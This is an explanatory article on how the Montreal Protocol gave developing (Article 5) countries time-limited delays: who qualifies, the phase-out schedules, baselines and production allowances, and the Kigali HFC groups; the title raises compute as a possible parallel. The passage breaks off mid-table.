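# Time-limited differentiation for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, and whether it offers a model for compute

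## What did the Montreal Protocol require, and why did developing countries get more time?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty of September 1987 that requires countries to limit, and in most cases end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework agreement on research and monitoring that required no cuts. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989 and had 198 parties by late 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

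Developing countries that qualify under the treaty's Article 5 ("Article 5 parties") face controls on the same chemicals as all other members ("non-Article 5 parties"), but the controls take effect years later for them. A similar problem of unequal terms has since come up for compute, the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. In 2025 the United States sorted countries into tiers for buying these chips, and soon dropped the scheme.

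### The chemicals and the damage

Ozone in the stratosphere, about nine to thirty miles up, screens out more than 99 per cent of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Thinner ozone lets more of it through, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and marine life. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nontoxic and don't react with other chemicals near the ground, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, to make insulating foam, to propel aerosol sprays and to clean electronic parts. Because they are so stable, they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules in a chain reaction. Halons, used mainly in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which destroys ozone even more efficiently.

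The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described in 1974 how chlorine destroys ozone. Governments hesitated for another decade, until British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, published the day after the treaty vote, reported that the "hole" was by then a 40 per cent loss of ozone over an area the size of the United States.

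A leaking refrigerator in Lagos does the same damage to the ozone layer as one in Detroit, because CFCs last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. No country can therefore protect the ozone above its own territory by cutting only its own emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) hosted the talks, and its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April 1987 session in Geneva records that scientists advising the negotiators expected larger ozone losses at high latitudes than near the equator. Many developing countries lie where the expected loss was smallest, so they had less reason to pay for a remedy.

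### Production, consumption and the weighting

The Protocol limits countries' production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances but does not directly limit emissions. Emissions are hard to count because a refrigerator or foam panel can hold its CFCs for many years before it leaks or is scrapped, whereas factories and customs offices can record what firms make and ship.

Negotiators disagreed over whether to limit production or consumption. The European Community wanted to limit production, arguing that CFCs that were never made could not be emitted. The United States wanted to limit consumption. In an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the US negotiator Robert Reinstein says that European firms exported about 40 per cent of their output, so under a production limit alone they could have kept supplying customers at home and cut exports instead.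 Countries that imported their CFCs, as most developing countries did, would have had the most to lose. Sweden's delegate proposed a compromise on behalf of both sides, which was to limit both production and consumption.

The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Since some chemicals do far more damage than others, each tonne also carries a weight, its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). The ODP combines how long a substance survives in the atmosphere with how efficiently it destroys ozone, on a scale where CFC-11 counts as 1. For each group of chemicals, a country's consumption is therefore

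Consumption = sum over all substances of ODP × (production + imports − exports)

Suppose a country of ten million people makes one CFC and imports another, along with a little halon.

| Substance | Produced (t) | Imported (t) | Exported (t) | Net (t) | ODP | Weighted (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 1.0 | 700 |
| CFC-113 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Halon-1301 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

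The country's CFC consumption is 860 weighted tonnes and its halon consumption is 200. The limits apply to each group separately, so the country may substitute one CFC for another within its total but cannot make up for excess CFCs by consuming less halon. Twenty tonnes of halon count for more under this weighting than 200 tonnes of CFC-113. The definitions in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as since amended, also exclude any amount that a country destroys by an approved method or uses up entirely in making other chemicals.

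### The bargain of 1987

Developed countries used most of these chemicals. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) put world consumption in 1986 at about 1,172,000 tonnes, unweighted, with developed countries accounting for 87.9 per cent and developing countries for 12.1 per cent. The United States alone used 28 per cent and the European Community 27 per cent. Brazil, one of the larger users in the developing world, used just under 1 per cent. UNEP estimated some of the figures itself, including China's, but no plausible correction would change the overall pattern.

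Negotiators disagreed about how deep the cuts should go. In April 1987 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, proposed freezing production and then cutting it by a fifth every two years until it reached zero in 2000. The United States asked for a 95 per cent reduction by the end of the century. The European Community offered an automatic 20 per cent cut, with reviews to decide whether to go further. The compromise froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then required them to fall 20 per cent below that level by mid-1994 and 50 per cent below it by mid-1999. It required only a freeze for halons.

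The protocol's original exception for developing countries, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 5*, let a country delay each of these steps by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. Such a country would have reached the 50 per cent cut in 2009 instead of 1999. During the delay its consumption could grow, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person. The country in the example above, at about 0.11 kilograms, could have nearly tripled its consumption within this limit. Its later cuts would count from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Awkwardly, this meant that a country that expanded before 1995 would start its reductions from a higher level.

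Most developing countries imported their CFCs, so the treaty also let producers in industrial countries exceed their own limits to supply those countries. They could exceed them by 10 per cent of their 1986 output at first, and by 15 per cent after the last cut. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that the real reduction would therefore be about 35 per cent.

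### Fairness and arithmetic

Argentina made the case for special treatment most plainly. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), its delegate told the Vienna session of February 1987 that more than 80 per cent of the pollution came from industrialized countries, which consumed several times as much per person, so a single global limit would discriminate against those who had done least harm. He added that poor countries could not replace the chemicals. The consumption figures support his argument. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that developed countries had under a quarter of the world's people and used 88 per cent of the CFCs, which works out at more than twenty times as much per head as the rest of the world.

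Few delegates disputed the principle. Sweden, which wanted an immediate freeze, suggested that developing countries should be allowed to use more, within limits. Reinstein also saw their position as fundamentally different, because industrial countries had to convert equipment they had already paid for, while developing countries had mostly not yet built theirs.

The size of the exception was harder to settle. Argentina's delegate warned that a treaty that shut developing countries out would encourage firms to build CFC plants there, where no controls would apply. A generous delay would bring these countries into the treaty, but it would also let their CFC consumption rise while everyone else's fell. The April draft offered two possible ceilings, 0.1 and 0.2 kilograms per person, and two possible periods, five and ten years. The final text set a ten-year period and a ceiling above both figures.

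That ceiling was very high for the most populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people, so at 0.3 kilograms each it could have consumed some 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the United States used in 1986. India and China together had 35 per cent of the world's roughly five billion people, so at the ceiling they would have used around 525,000 tonnes. Halving consumption in every developed country would have saved about 515,000 tonnes. The two countries could therefore have offset nearly all of that saving while complying with the Protocol.

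Pfluger repeats a stronger projection, that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double 1986 CFC production even if all four kept to the Protocol. The ceiling would not have allowed that much, since it limited the four to a little over 600,000 tonnes, about half of world consumption in 1986. The ceiling was not a forecast either, and all the developing countries still outside the treaty in 1991 had together used only about 75,000 tonnes in 1986. In Geneva, an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency thought the scientists' models probably underestimated growth in developing countries, while European industry representatives questioned the projections. But the cuts were shallow enough that even a rise much smaller than a doubling would have offset a good part of them.

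### Why India and China stayed out

India did not attend the Montreal conference, and China did not sign. Neither country had sent experts to the sessions in Vienna and Geneva that shaped the treaty. Eleven developing countries did send experts to Geneva, so Reinstein overstates it in remembering them as basically absent from the talks. Still, Ghana's delegate complained in Geneva that developing countries were very thinly represented, and Colombia approved the session's report only with reservations because nobody had translated the working papers into Spanish.

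Developing countries' ten-year delay postponed the cost of giving up CFCs but did not reduce it. Article 5 committed the parties to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, but it did not specify how much aid or who would pay. China and India insisted that industrial countries cover the full extra cost. Both had been investing in the CFC industry, which the treaty was meant to shut down. By 1989, Pfluger writes, China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. A Chinese environmental official acknowledged that, with a fifth of the world's people, his country would suffer most if the ozone layer failed, but said it would keep making the chemicals because modernization came first.

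India's government also argued that those who had caused the damage should repair it. It feared that Indian firms would come to depend on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, a dependence that critics called "green imperialism". It therefore pressed for the transfer of the technology, but the manufacturers, who held the patents, resisted. Conversion would also be difficult because two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and officials did not know how to find them.

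Both countries joined the Protocol after the London meeting of 1990, where the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay for the transition. Pfluger dates their accession to June 1990, but UNEP's list of May 1991 still shows both as non-parties, and India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure* gives 1992 for India.

### Adjustments and amendments

The London meeting also turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later a meeting in Copenhagen brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The parties could move that quickly because they can change the Protocol in two ways.

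An adjustment tightens the controls on substances that the treaty already lists. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail they can decide by a two-thirds vote. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without national ratification. Adding new substances or duties requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the faster CFC dates adopted by adjustment in Copenhagen became binding on all parties in September 1993. By then, only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, which brought ten more CFCs and two solvents under control.

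An adjustment passed by a two-thirds majority can bind a country against its will. The 1987 text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community together accounted for about 60 per cent, so nothing could pass if both opposed it, and developing countries had no comparable veto. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement that, among the parties present and voting, a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others must also support any adjustment put to a vote. Since then, neither group has been able to impose an earlier date on the other by vote.

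## Who counts as an Article 5 party, and does the status ever end?

The 1987 treaty offered its ten-year delay to developing countries but did not define "developing country". To become an Article 5 party, a country therefore needed the other parties to accept that it was developing, and its consumption of CFCs and halons per person had to be below the treaty's limit.

### The consumption test

A developing country passes the test if its annual consumption of the chemicals in the treaty's Annex A is less than 0.3 kilograms per person, weighted by ozone depletion potential. These chemicals are the original five CFCs and three halons. The current text of Article 5, published by UNEP, allows a country to meet this test on the day the Protocol takes effect for it or at any later time until 1 January 1999. A country that joined while over the limit could therefore still qualify by cutting its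 consumption before 1999. A country that joins after that must be under the limit on the day the Protocol takes effect for it.

Article 5 gives no reason for the 1999 cut-off, but the parties had good cause to set a deadline. Industrial countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, as did developing countries that used too much to qualify for Article 5. Once such a country stopped, its consumption would fall below 0.3 kilograms per person, and it would qualify for a delay it no longer needed. From 1999, the cut-off prevented this.

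During its delay, an Article 5 party may consume up to 0.2 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals in Annex B, the ten further CFCs and two solvents that the London Amendment added. This ceiling is lower than the 0.3 kilograms for Annex A, and it does not affect who qualifies for Article 5 status. A country of ten million people, for example, could use up to 2,000 weighted tonnes of Annex B chemicals a year. Using more than that when it joined would not disqualify it, but would put it over the ceiling from the start.

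An Article 5 party that later went over a ceiling did not automatically lose its status. In 1992, the parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision IV/15* to consider such cases one at a time, at the country's request. The Implementation Committee, which examines suspected breaches, would look for an "amicable solution" and could recommend a schedule of reductions or technical and financial help.

### Who is "developing"

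At their first meeting, in May 1989, the parties adopted a list of 130 countries that counted as developing, which Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) reproduces in full. The list includes China and India, although neither had yet joined the Protocol, as well as South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Romania, Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus. It does not include Turkey, South Africa or the Soviet Union.

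Three years later the parties considered whether to adopt criteria for future cases. A working group advised against it, and UNEP's *Decision IV/7* records that the parties should consider each application individually. As a result, the Protocol sets no income level at which a country stops being "developing". This made admission easier, since an applicant needed only the agreement of the other parties. It also left the parties with no agreed measure for telling a member that it no longer belonged in the category.

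### Countries that moved in and out

In the early 1990s a country's status depended on its latest consumption figures. In November 1993 the parties classed Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as not operating under Article 5, because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. UNEP's *Decision V/4* allowed for them to be reclassified if new data showed a lower level. It also reclassified Malta and Bahrain as operating under Article 5, with effect from 1991, because their data put them under the limit.

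Many governments had no reliable figures, so the Ozone Secretariat classified their countries provisionally. In 1994 the parties limited this to two years, with up to two more for a country that had sought help with its data. UNEP's *Decision VI/5* also removed Article 5 status from any provisionally classified country that failed to report its base-year consumption within a year of the Multilateral Fund approving its national programme. Under another rule, countries could correct a past year's figures, but the correction did not change their classification for that year. Despite these limits, in 2003 the parties were still dealing with provisionally classified countries that had not reported data, according to UNEP's list of that year's decisions.

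Other countries asked to join or leave the group. The table lists the requests in UNEP's *Decisions on definitions and classification*, by the year of the meeting that dealt with them.

| Year | Asked to come in | Asked to come off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Georgia | |
| 1997 | Moldova, South Africa, Brunei Darussalam | |
| 2000 | Kyrgyzstan | Slovenia |
| 2002 | Armenia | |
| 2004 | Turkmenistan | Malta |
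| 2005 | | Cyprus |
| 2007 | | Romania |
| 2013 | | Croatia |

Five of the seven countries that asked for Article 5 status were former Soviet republics, which were not separate states when the parties drew up the 1989 list. Georgia applied in the year industrial countries had to stop consuming CFCs. A United States regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, lists Armenia and Brunei Darussalam among the Article 5 parties as of March 2014. By late 2025, Turkmenistan was seeking a second instalment from the Fund for its HFC plan.

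Azerbaijan, another former Soviet republic, remained a non-Article 5 party. In July 2026 it asked to be covered by two paragraphs of the HFC rules that give certain non-Article 5 parties a slower start. Other delegations wanted more information before agreeing, so the parties put the request on the agenda of their November meeting.

Countries that gained Article 5 status late got only what was left of the ten-year grace period. Decision VI/5 limited a reclassified country to "the remainder" of it, and the treaty counts the delay from the industrial countries' dates, regardless of when a country joins. All Article 5 parties had to end their consumption of CFCs by 2010, so a country that gained the status in 2004 had six years left.

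The five countries that asked to leave are all now members of the European Union. Malta, Romania and Croatia made their requests in the year they joined, Cyprus a year after joining and Slovenia four years before. EU law already required members to meet the industrial countries' deadlines or earlier ones, so Article 5 status would have given them no extra time. But leaving meant that they had to pay into the Fund and could not draw on it.

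### Rich countries inside the group

South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which the parties kept out of Article 5 in 1993, are all Article 5 parties today. Decision VI/5, adopted in 1994, covers such changes. A developing country that the parties first classified outside Article 5 and that later moves into it does not have to pay into the Fund. The decision "urged" these countries not to ask the Fund for money for their national programmes, but they could seek other assistance. That request does not apply to a country that the parties first classified outside the group on incomplete data, if complete data later showed the classification was wrong.

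A wealthy member could therefore have the extra time but not the money. Although the wording is a request and not a ban, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not used the Fund to pay for their national phase-outs. This suited the contributors, who would have had to pay more if these countries had claimed on the Fund but paid nothing extra for their delay.

The parties also considered extra time to comply and funding separately for South Africa. They took up its application for developing-country status in 1997 and its eligibility for the Fund's assistance ten years later. By the end of 2025, the Fund's executive committee had received a South African plan for HFCs.

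### A delay that expires and a status that does not

Each delay under Article 5 has an end date. The delay for CFCs ended in 2010 and the one for methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2015. HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs, must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing existing equipment. The last reduction in HFCs comes in 2045 for most Article 5 parties and in 2047 for a second group.

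Article 5 status has no end date. The article provided for a single review, by 1995, of the developing countries' schedules and of whether they were getting the money and technology they needed. That review did not reconsider who belonged in the group. When the parties brought new classes of chemicals under control, they gave a new delay to every "Party operating under paragraph 1", the paragraph containing the original entry test. A country's use of CFCs in the 1990s therefore still determines when it must cut its use of HFCs in the 2040s.

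The entry test can no longer remove any country from Article 5. A country needed to be under the limit only once, either on joining or before 1999, and later growth makes no difference. With CFCs and halons phased out, almost every country, including rich ones, now consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person. The only condition that could still separate Article 5 parties from the rest is that they are "developing", and the parties declined to set criteria for that.

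Article 5 status also brings a share of power in the Protocol's institutions. According to UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), a briefing note for the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Article 5 parties hold seven of the fourteen seats on the Fund's executive committee. They also supply one of the two co-chairs of the working group that prepares the yearly meetings. Since London, a majority of Article 5 parties has been able to block an adjustment that comes to a vote. If a large country left the group, the group would lose that country's influence in these bodies, so other Article 5 parties have reason to want it to stay.

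The parties could in principle remove a country from the list by a decision like the one that added it, but every removal in UNEP's index began with a request from the country concerned. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties split Article 5 countries into two groups and gave the second more time, but they did not change which countries had Article 5 status. The second group includes Oman, a Gulf oil exporter.

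### China and the size of the group

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counts 147 Article 5 countries, about three-quarters of the Protocol's 198 parties. The briefing, by a campaign group that follows the Multilateral Fund closely, gives the number without China as 143 rather than 146 and does not explain the difference. The figures come from reports that countries file with the Fund, so the count without China probably leaves out South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

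China consumes far more HCFCs than most other Article 5 countries. The briefing reports that servicing refrigeration equipment made up 58 per cent of the group's HCFC consumption in 2024, weighted by ODP, and 93.76 per cent if China is left out. Both figures can be right only if China accounted for at least 38 per cent of the total. Its real share must be higher, because 38 per cent would be correct only if China used no HCFCs for servicing.

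None of this counted against China's entry, because the test divides consumption by population. The developing countries still outside the treaty in 1991 had together consumed about 75,000 tonnes in 1986. Even if China had used all of it, its consumption would have been about 0.07 kilograms per person before weighting, less than a quarter of the limit.

The United States has made the most direct challenge to China's place in the group. When the Senate approved ratification of the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it declared that China is not a developing country and directed the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the 1989 list. The case for removal is that the list reflects China as it was in 1989, a poor country with a small chemical industry. China has since become the world's second-largest economy and a leading producer of the chemicals and their substitutes, so it is hard to argue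 that it needs an extra decade or other countries' money to make the switch.

The case against removal rests partly on Argentina's 1987 argument that limits should take account of use per person. Removal would also be difficult in practice. Industrial countries had to end nearly all HCFC consumption by 2020, while China's schedule runs to 2030. If China lost its status at once, it would immediately be in breach unless the parties gave it a transitional schedule, which would be another delay. They could avoid that by keeping its existing dates and withholding the delay only for chemicals they add later. China would still have to agree, or the other parties would have to overrule one of the largest producers in the system.

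A much smaller case has shown how reluctant the parties are to discuss Article 5 status. In July 2025 the State of Palestine asked for recognition as an Article 5 party so that it could receive help from the Fund. Many delegations supported the request, but others had questions about Palestine's consumption data and its ratification of the Protocol's amendments, and the meeting did not reach consensus. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report from November 2026, still listed Palestine among the 22 parties that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment.

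Palestine asked to postpone the item when the parties met in Nairobi in November 2025. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records an unnamed delegate repeating that the request would involve discussing the classification of Article 5 parties more generally. Another replied that the parties should keep to technical matters and avoid "broader, politicized issues".

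## How long were the delays, and how were the schedules built?

A country's Article 5 status determines which timetable it follows. The parties wrote these timetables between 1987 and 2016, one group of chemicals at a time, and most have the same parts.

### The parts of a schedule

Each schedule sets cuts relative to a baseline, a past level of consumption or production. For CFCs, an industrial country's baseline is its 1986 level, while an Article 5 party's is its average for 1995 to 1997. The Ozone Secretariat distinguishes the baseline from the "base year", the first year for which a country must report data. The base year for CFCs is 1986, even for Article 5 parties.

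The first control is usually a freeze at the country's baseline. Percentage cuts follow every few years until the limit reaches zero or, for HFCs, a small share of the baseline. Each cut is a percentage of the baseline, not of the previous year's use, so a country that cuts early does not lower its own later limits.

The schedule for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent also used to make CFCs, had no freeze. Article 5 parties took their average consumption for 1998 to 2000 as the baseline, and from January 2005 their consumption had to be 85 per cent below it. Until then, their only limit was 0.2 kilograms per person for all Annex B chemicals combined.

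Even when a limit is zero, the parties can permit uses that they agree are essential or, for methyl bromide, critical. The methyl bromide limits also do not apply to fumigation for quarantine or before shipment, and this exemption has no end date for either group.

HCFCs have a further allowance because air conditioners remain in use after it becomes illegal to make their refrigerant. Industrial countries may consume up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year from 2020 to 2029, and Article 5 parties may consume an average of 2.5 per cent a year from 2030 to 2039. With a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes, an industrial country could use 5 tonnes a year, or 50 in all. An Article 5 party could use 250 tonnes in all and, because its limit is an average, could use most of that in the first few years. Both groups may use these HCFCs only to service cooling and fire-protection equipment already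 in place at the phase-out date, as a solvent in making rocket engines, and in medical sprays for burns.

### Final dates and the gap between them

The table shows the last step for each group of countries, based on the current control articles in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* and the text of Article 5 published by UNEP. All dates are 1 January.

| Substance | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties | Gap (years) |
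|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 | 14 |
| Halons | 1994 | 2010 | 16 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1996 | 2010 | 14 |
| Methyl chloroform | 1996 | 2015 | 19 |
| Methyl bromide | 2005 | 2015 | 10 |
| HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| HFCs, Group 1 (last cut) | 2036 | 2045 | 9 |
| HFCs, Group 2 (last cut) | 2036 | 2047 | 11 |

Article 5 allows a ten-year delay, but the actual gap for CFCs, halons and the two solvents is much longer because the ten years run from a timetable that industrial countries later abandoned. The parties adopted that timetable in London, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) reproduces it. It required industrial countries to cut CFCs by 50 per cent in 1995 and 85 per cent in 1997, and to end them in 2000. Adding ten years gives the Article 5 dates of 2005, 2007 and 2010.

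In 1992 the parties brought forward the industrial countries' dates for CFCs, requiring a 75 per cent cut in 1994 and a complete phase-out in 1996. Under Article 5, such changes could not apply to developing countries until the parties had reviewed those countries' schedules, which they did in Vienna in December 1995. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) records the outcome, a ten-year delay from the measures "adopted by the Second Meeting of the Parties in London". Developing countries therefore kept their London dates, and the gap between the two groups' CFC phase-outs grew from ten years to fourteen.

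Methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent, has the longest gap for the same reason. The London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), gave industrial countries until 2005 to phase it out. They later brought their own deadline forward to 1996, while the Article 5 deadline stayed at 2015. Developing countries did not gain time in any of these cases. Industrial countries found they could move faster, and the parties did not ask developing countries to keep pace.

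The parties set the Article 5 dates for methyl bromide separately. In Vienna they agreed to phase it out in industrial countries by 2010, but for Article 5 parties they agreed only to a freeze in 2002, at the average level of 1995 to 1998, with no cuts and no final date. At the 1997 meeting in Montreal, industrial countries moved their phase-out date to 2005, and Article 5 parties accepted a 20 per cent cut in 2005 and a phase-out by 2015. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* includes these later changes.

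Developing countries got no delay for two minor classes of chemicals. Every party had to phase out hydrobromofluorocarbons by 1996 and bromochloromethane by 2002. Neither had much of a market, so few developing countries had anything to convert.

### The CFC schedule in numbers

A developing country's CFC baseline is its average annual consumption from 1995 to 1997, capped at 0.3 kilograms per person. A country of ten million people that averaged 2,000 weighted tonnes a year consumed 0.2 kilograms per person, so its baseline is the full 2,000 tonnes. A country of five million with the same total consumption used 0.4 kilograms per person, so the cap reduces its baseline to 1,500 tonnes.

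| From | Share of baseline | Limit, 10 million people (t) | Limit, 5 million people (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 100% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| January 2005 | 50% | 1,000 | 750 |
| January 2007 | 15% | 300 | 225 |
| January 2010 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For the smaller country, the "freeze" is really a cut of a quarter. The country had been over the 0.3-kilogram ceiling that applied during the grace period, and the rule kept that excess out of its later limits. A country under the ceiling could also face a cut if its consumption rose in 1998, because it had to return to its average for the baseline years by July 1999.

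Developing countries started later and also cut consumption more slowly. Industrial countries went from the freeze to zero in six and a half years, while Article 5 parties took ten and a half. After its freeze, the country of ten million could lawfully consume 2,000 tonnes a year for five and a half years, 1,000 a year for two and 300 a year for three, a total of 13,900 tonnes. An industrial country with the same baseline could consume 10,000.

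### Why a later baseline rewards growth

Industrial countries could not raise their CFC baselines by using more, because the baseline year, 1986, was already over when governments signed the Protocol in September 1987. Developing countries, however, knew years in advance that their use in 1995 to 1997 would set their limits. If the country of ten million had used one more tonne in each of those three years, its baseline would have risen by one tonne, and the schedule would have let it consume almost seven more tonnes between 1999 and 2009.

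The incentive to raise the baseline is stronger for HCFCs. In 2007, the parties chose the average of 2009 and 2010 as the baseline for Article 5 parties. An extra tonne in each of those two years allows about 11.6 more tonnes between 2013 and 2039, counting the servicing allowance. The cap of 0.3 kilograms per person also limited CFC baselines, but Article 5 sets no such cap on HCFC or HFC baselines.

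This arithmetic shows what governments and firms stood to gain, but not that anyone expanded for that reason. Consumption in many developing countries was rising anyway as people bought refrigerators and air conditioners. *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties began to fall in 2023. Most of these countries have a baseline of 2020 to 2022, so the total peaked in the last year that counted toward their baselines. That timing is suggestive, but they also had a freeze coming in 2024, and importers may simply have been preparing for it.

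There is still a good argument for late baselines. A 1986 baseline would have tied most developing countries to consumption levels from a time when few of their people owned a refrigerator, so the grace period would have helped them little. Many governments also had no reliable figures for that year.

The parties used another method for industrial countries' HCFCs. They knew that HCFCs would have to replace some CFCs, so a baseline of past HCFC use alone would have been too low. An industrial country's baseline is therefore its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. A country that used 1,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs and 50,000 of CFCs in 1989 gets a baseline of 2,400 tonnes. This leaves room for growth, but countries could not increase their use to get a higher baseline because 1989 had already passed. The method would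 have suited developing countries less well, because their past use was small and a percentage of it would have added little.

### Extra production for "basic domestic needs"

Delayed limits on consumption do little for a country that cannot buy the chemicals, so the treaty let producers in industrial countries exceed their own limits to supply Article 5 parties. This extra output was tied to those parties' "basic domestic needs", a phrase missing from the treaty's list of definitions. An Article 5 party that still cannot find an adequate supply can notify the Secretariat, and the other parties must then consider what to do.

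The London rules of 1990 kept the original allowance, which was 10 per cent and later rose to 15 per cent. A country that made 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could therefore have kept making 15,000 tonnes a year for developing countries after its own limit reached zero. The allowance never shrank, although the developing countries buying these CFCs would have to halve their consumption in 2005 and end it in 2010.

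The parties corrected this in Beijing in 1999. They replaced the 15 per cent with each producer's actual average output for basic domestic needs in 1995 to 1997, then cut that amount to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. From 2005 onwards, these percentages and dates match the Article 5 consumption schedule, so supply now fell along with permitted demand. If the producer in the example had averaged 10,000 tonnes for developing countries, it could make 8,000 in 2003, 5,000 in 2005, 1,500 in 2007 and none from 2010.

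The allowances for halons and methyl bromide declined on similar schedules, reaching zero in 2010 and 2015 respectively. The parties did not extend the change to carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, so producers of these may still, on paper, exceed their limits by 15 per cent of their 1989 output. The allowance for HCFCs was 15 per cent of the baseline from 2004 and 10 per cent from 2010, and ended in 2020. The HFC controls have no such allowance.

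Some Article 5 parties, including China and India, had their own factories. Until 1997, Article 5 gave its members a baseline for consumption only, which suited importers better than countries that produced more than they used. The 1997 adjustment added a baseline for production, which was also the average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. These producers could also exceed their limits to supply other developing countries. For halons, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* lists an extra 10 per cent of the producer's baseline from 2002 and 15 per cent from 2010. The 15 per cent had little practical use because by then Article 5 parties had to stop consuming halons except for essential uses.

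The allowance harmed the ozone layer because it kept factories in industrial countries open after those countries had stopped using the chemicals themselves. Without it, developing countries would have had more reason to build new factories, as Argentina's delegate had warned in 1987, and the owners would have wanted to run them for decades.

### How the parties brought HCFCs forward in 2007

The 1995 Vienna meeting had given Article 5 parties a very loose HCFC schedule. They would freeze consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level, hold it there until 2040 and then drop to zero, with no control on production. Industrial countries were due to finish in 2020, twenty years earlier. Because the freeze was set at the 2015 level, an Article 5 party could raise its own cap by increasing consumption over the preceding two decades.

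In September 2007, again in Montreal, the parties adopted an adjustment that replaced this schedule. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* moved the baseline to the average of 2009 and 2010 and the freeze to 2013, and applied them to production as well as consumption. Cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025 lead to the end date of 2030. Industrial countries kept their end date of 2020 but agreed to faster interim cuts. Their 2010 cut rose to 75 per cent, from the 65 per cent listed in *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table by the southern African research centre SARDC.

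The gap between the groups fell from twenty years to ten, and the total amount of HCFCs that Article 5 parties could consume fell by an even larger proportion. The old schedule would have allowed twenty-four years' worth of consumption at the 2015 level from 2016 to 2039. The new one allows about 11.6 years' worth from 2013 to 2039 at the 2009–10 level, which was likely to be lower because demand was growing. The intermediate cuts also give the other parties a chance to notice a country in difficulty long before the final date, whereas under the old schedule a country could have complied for twenty-four years without converting any factories.

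The change also moved developing countries' own dates, which the parties had chosen not to do when they reviewed the CFC schedule in 1995.

### Two groups at Kigali

For HFCs, the parties gave up the single developing-country schedule. The amendment they adopted in Kigali in October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, has one timetable for most Article 5 parties ("Group 1"), including China and Brazil, and a later one for ten others ("Group 2"): Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The parties listed these ten in a decision at the same meeting, not in Article 5 itself, under which they "may decide" that a country follows the later dates.

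HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases but do not destroy ozone, so their schedules use tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each country's baseline combines the two methods described above, adding part of its HCFC baseline to its average HFC consumption over three years.

| | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC years in baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
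| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
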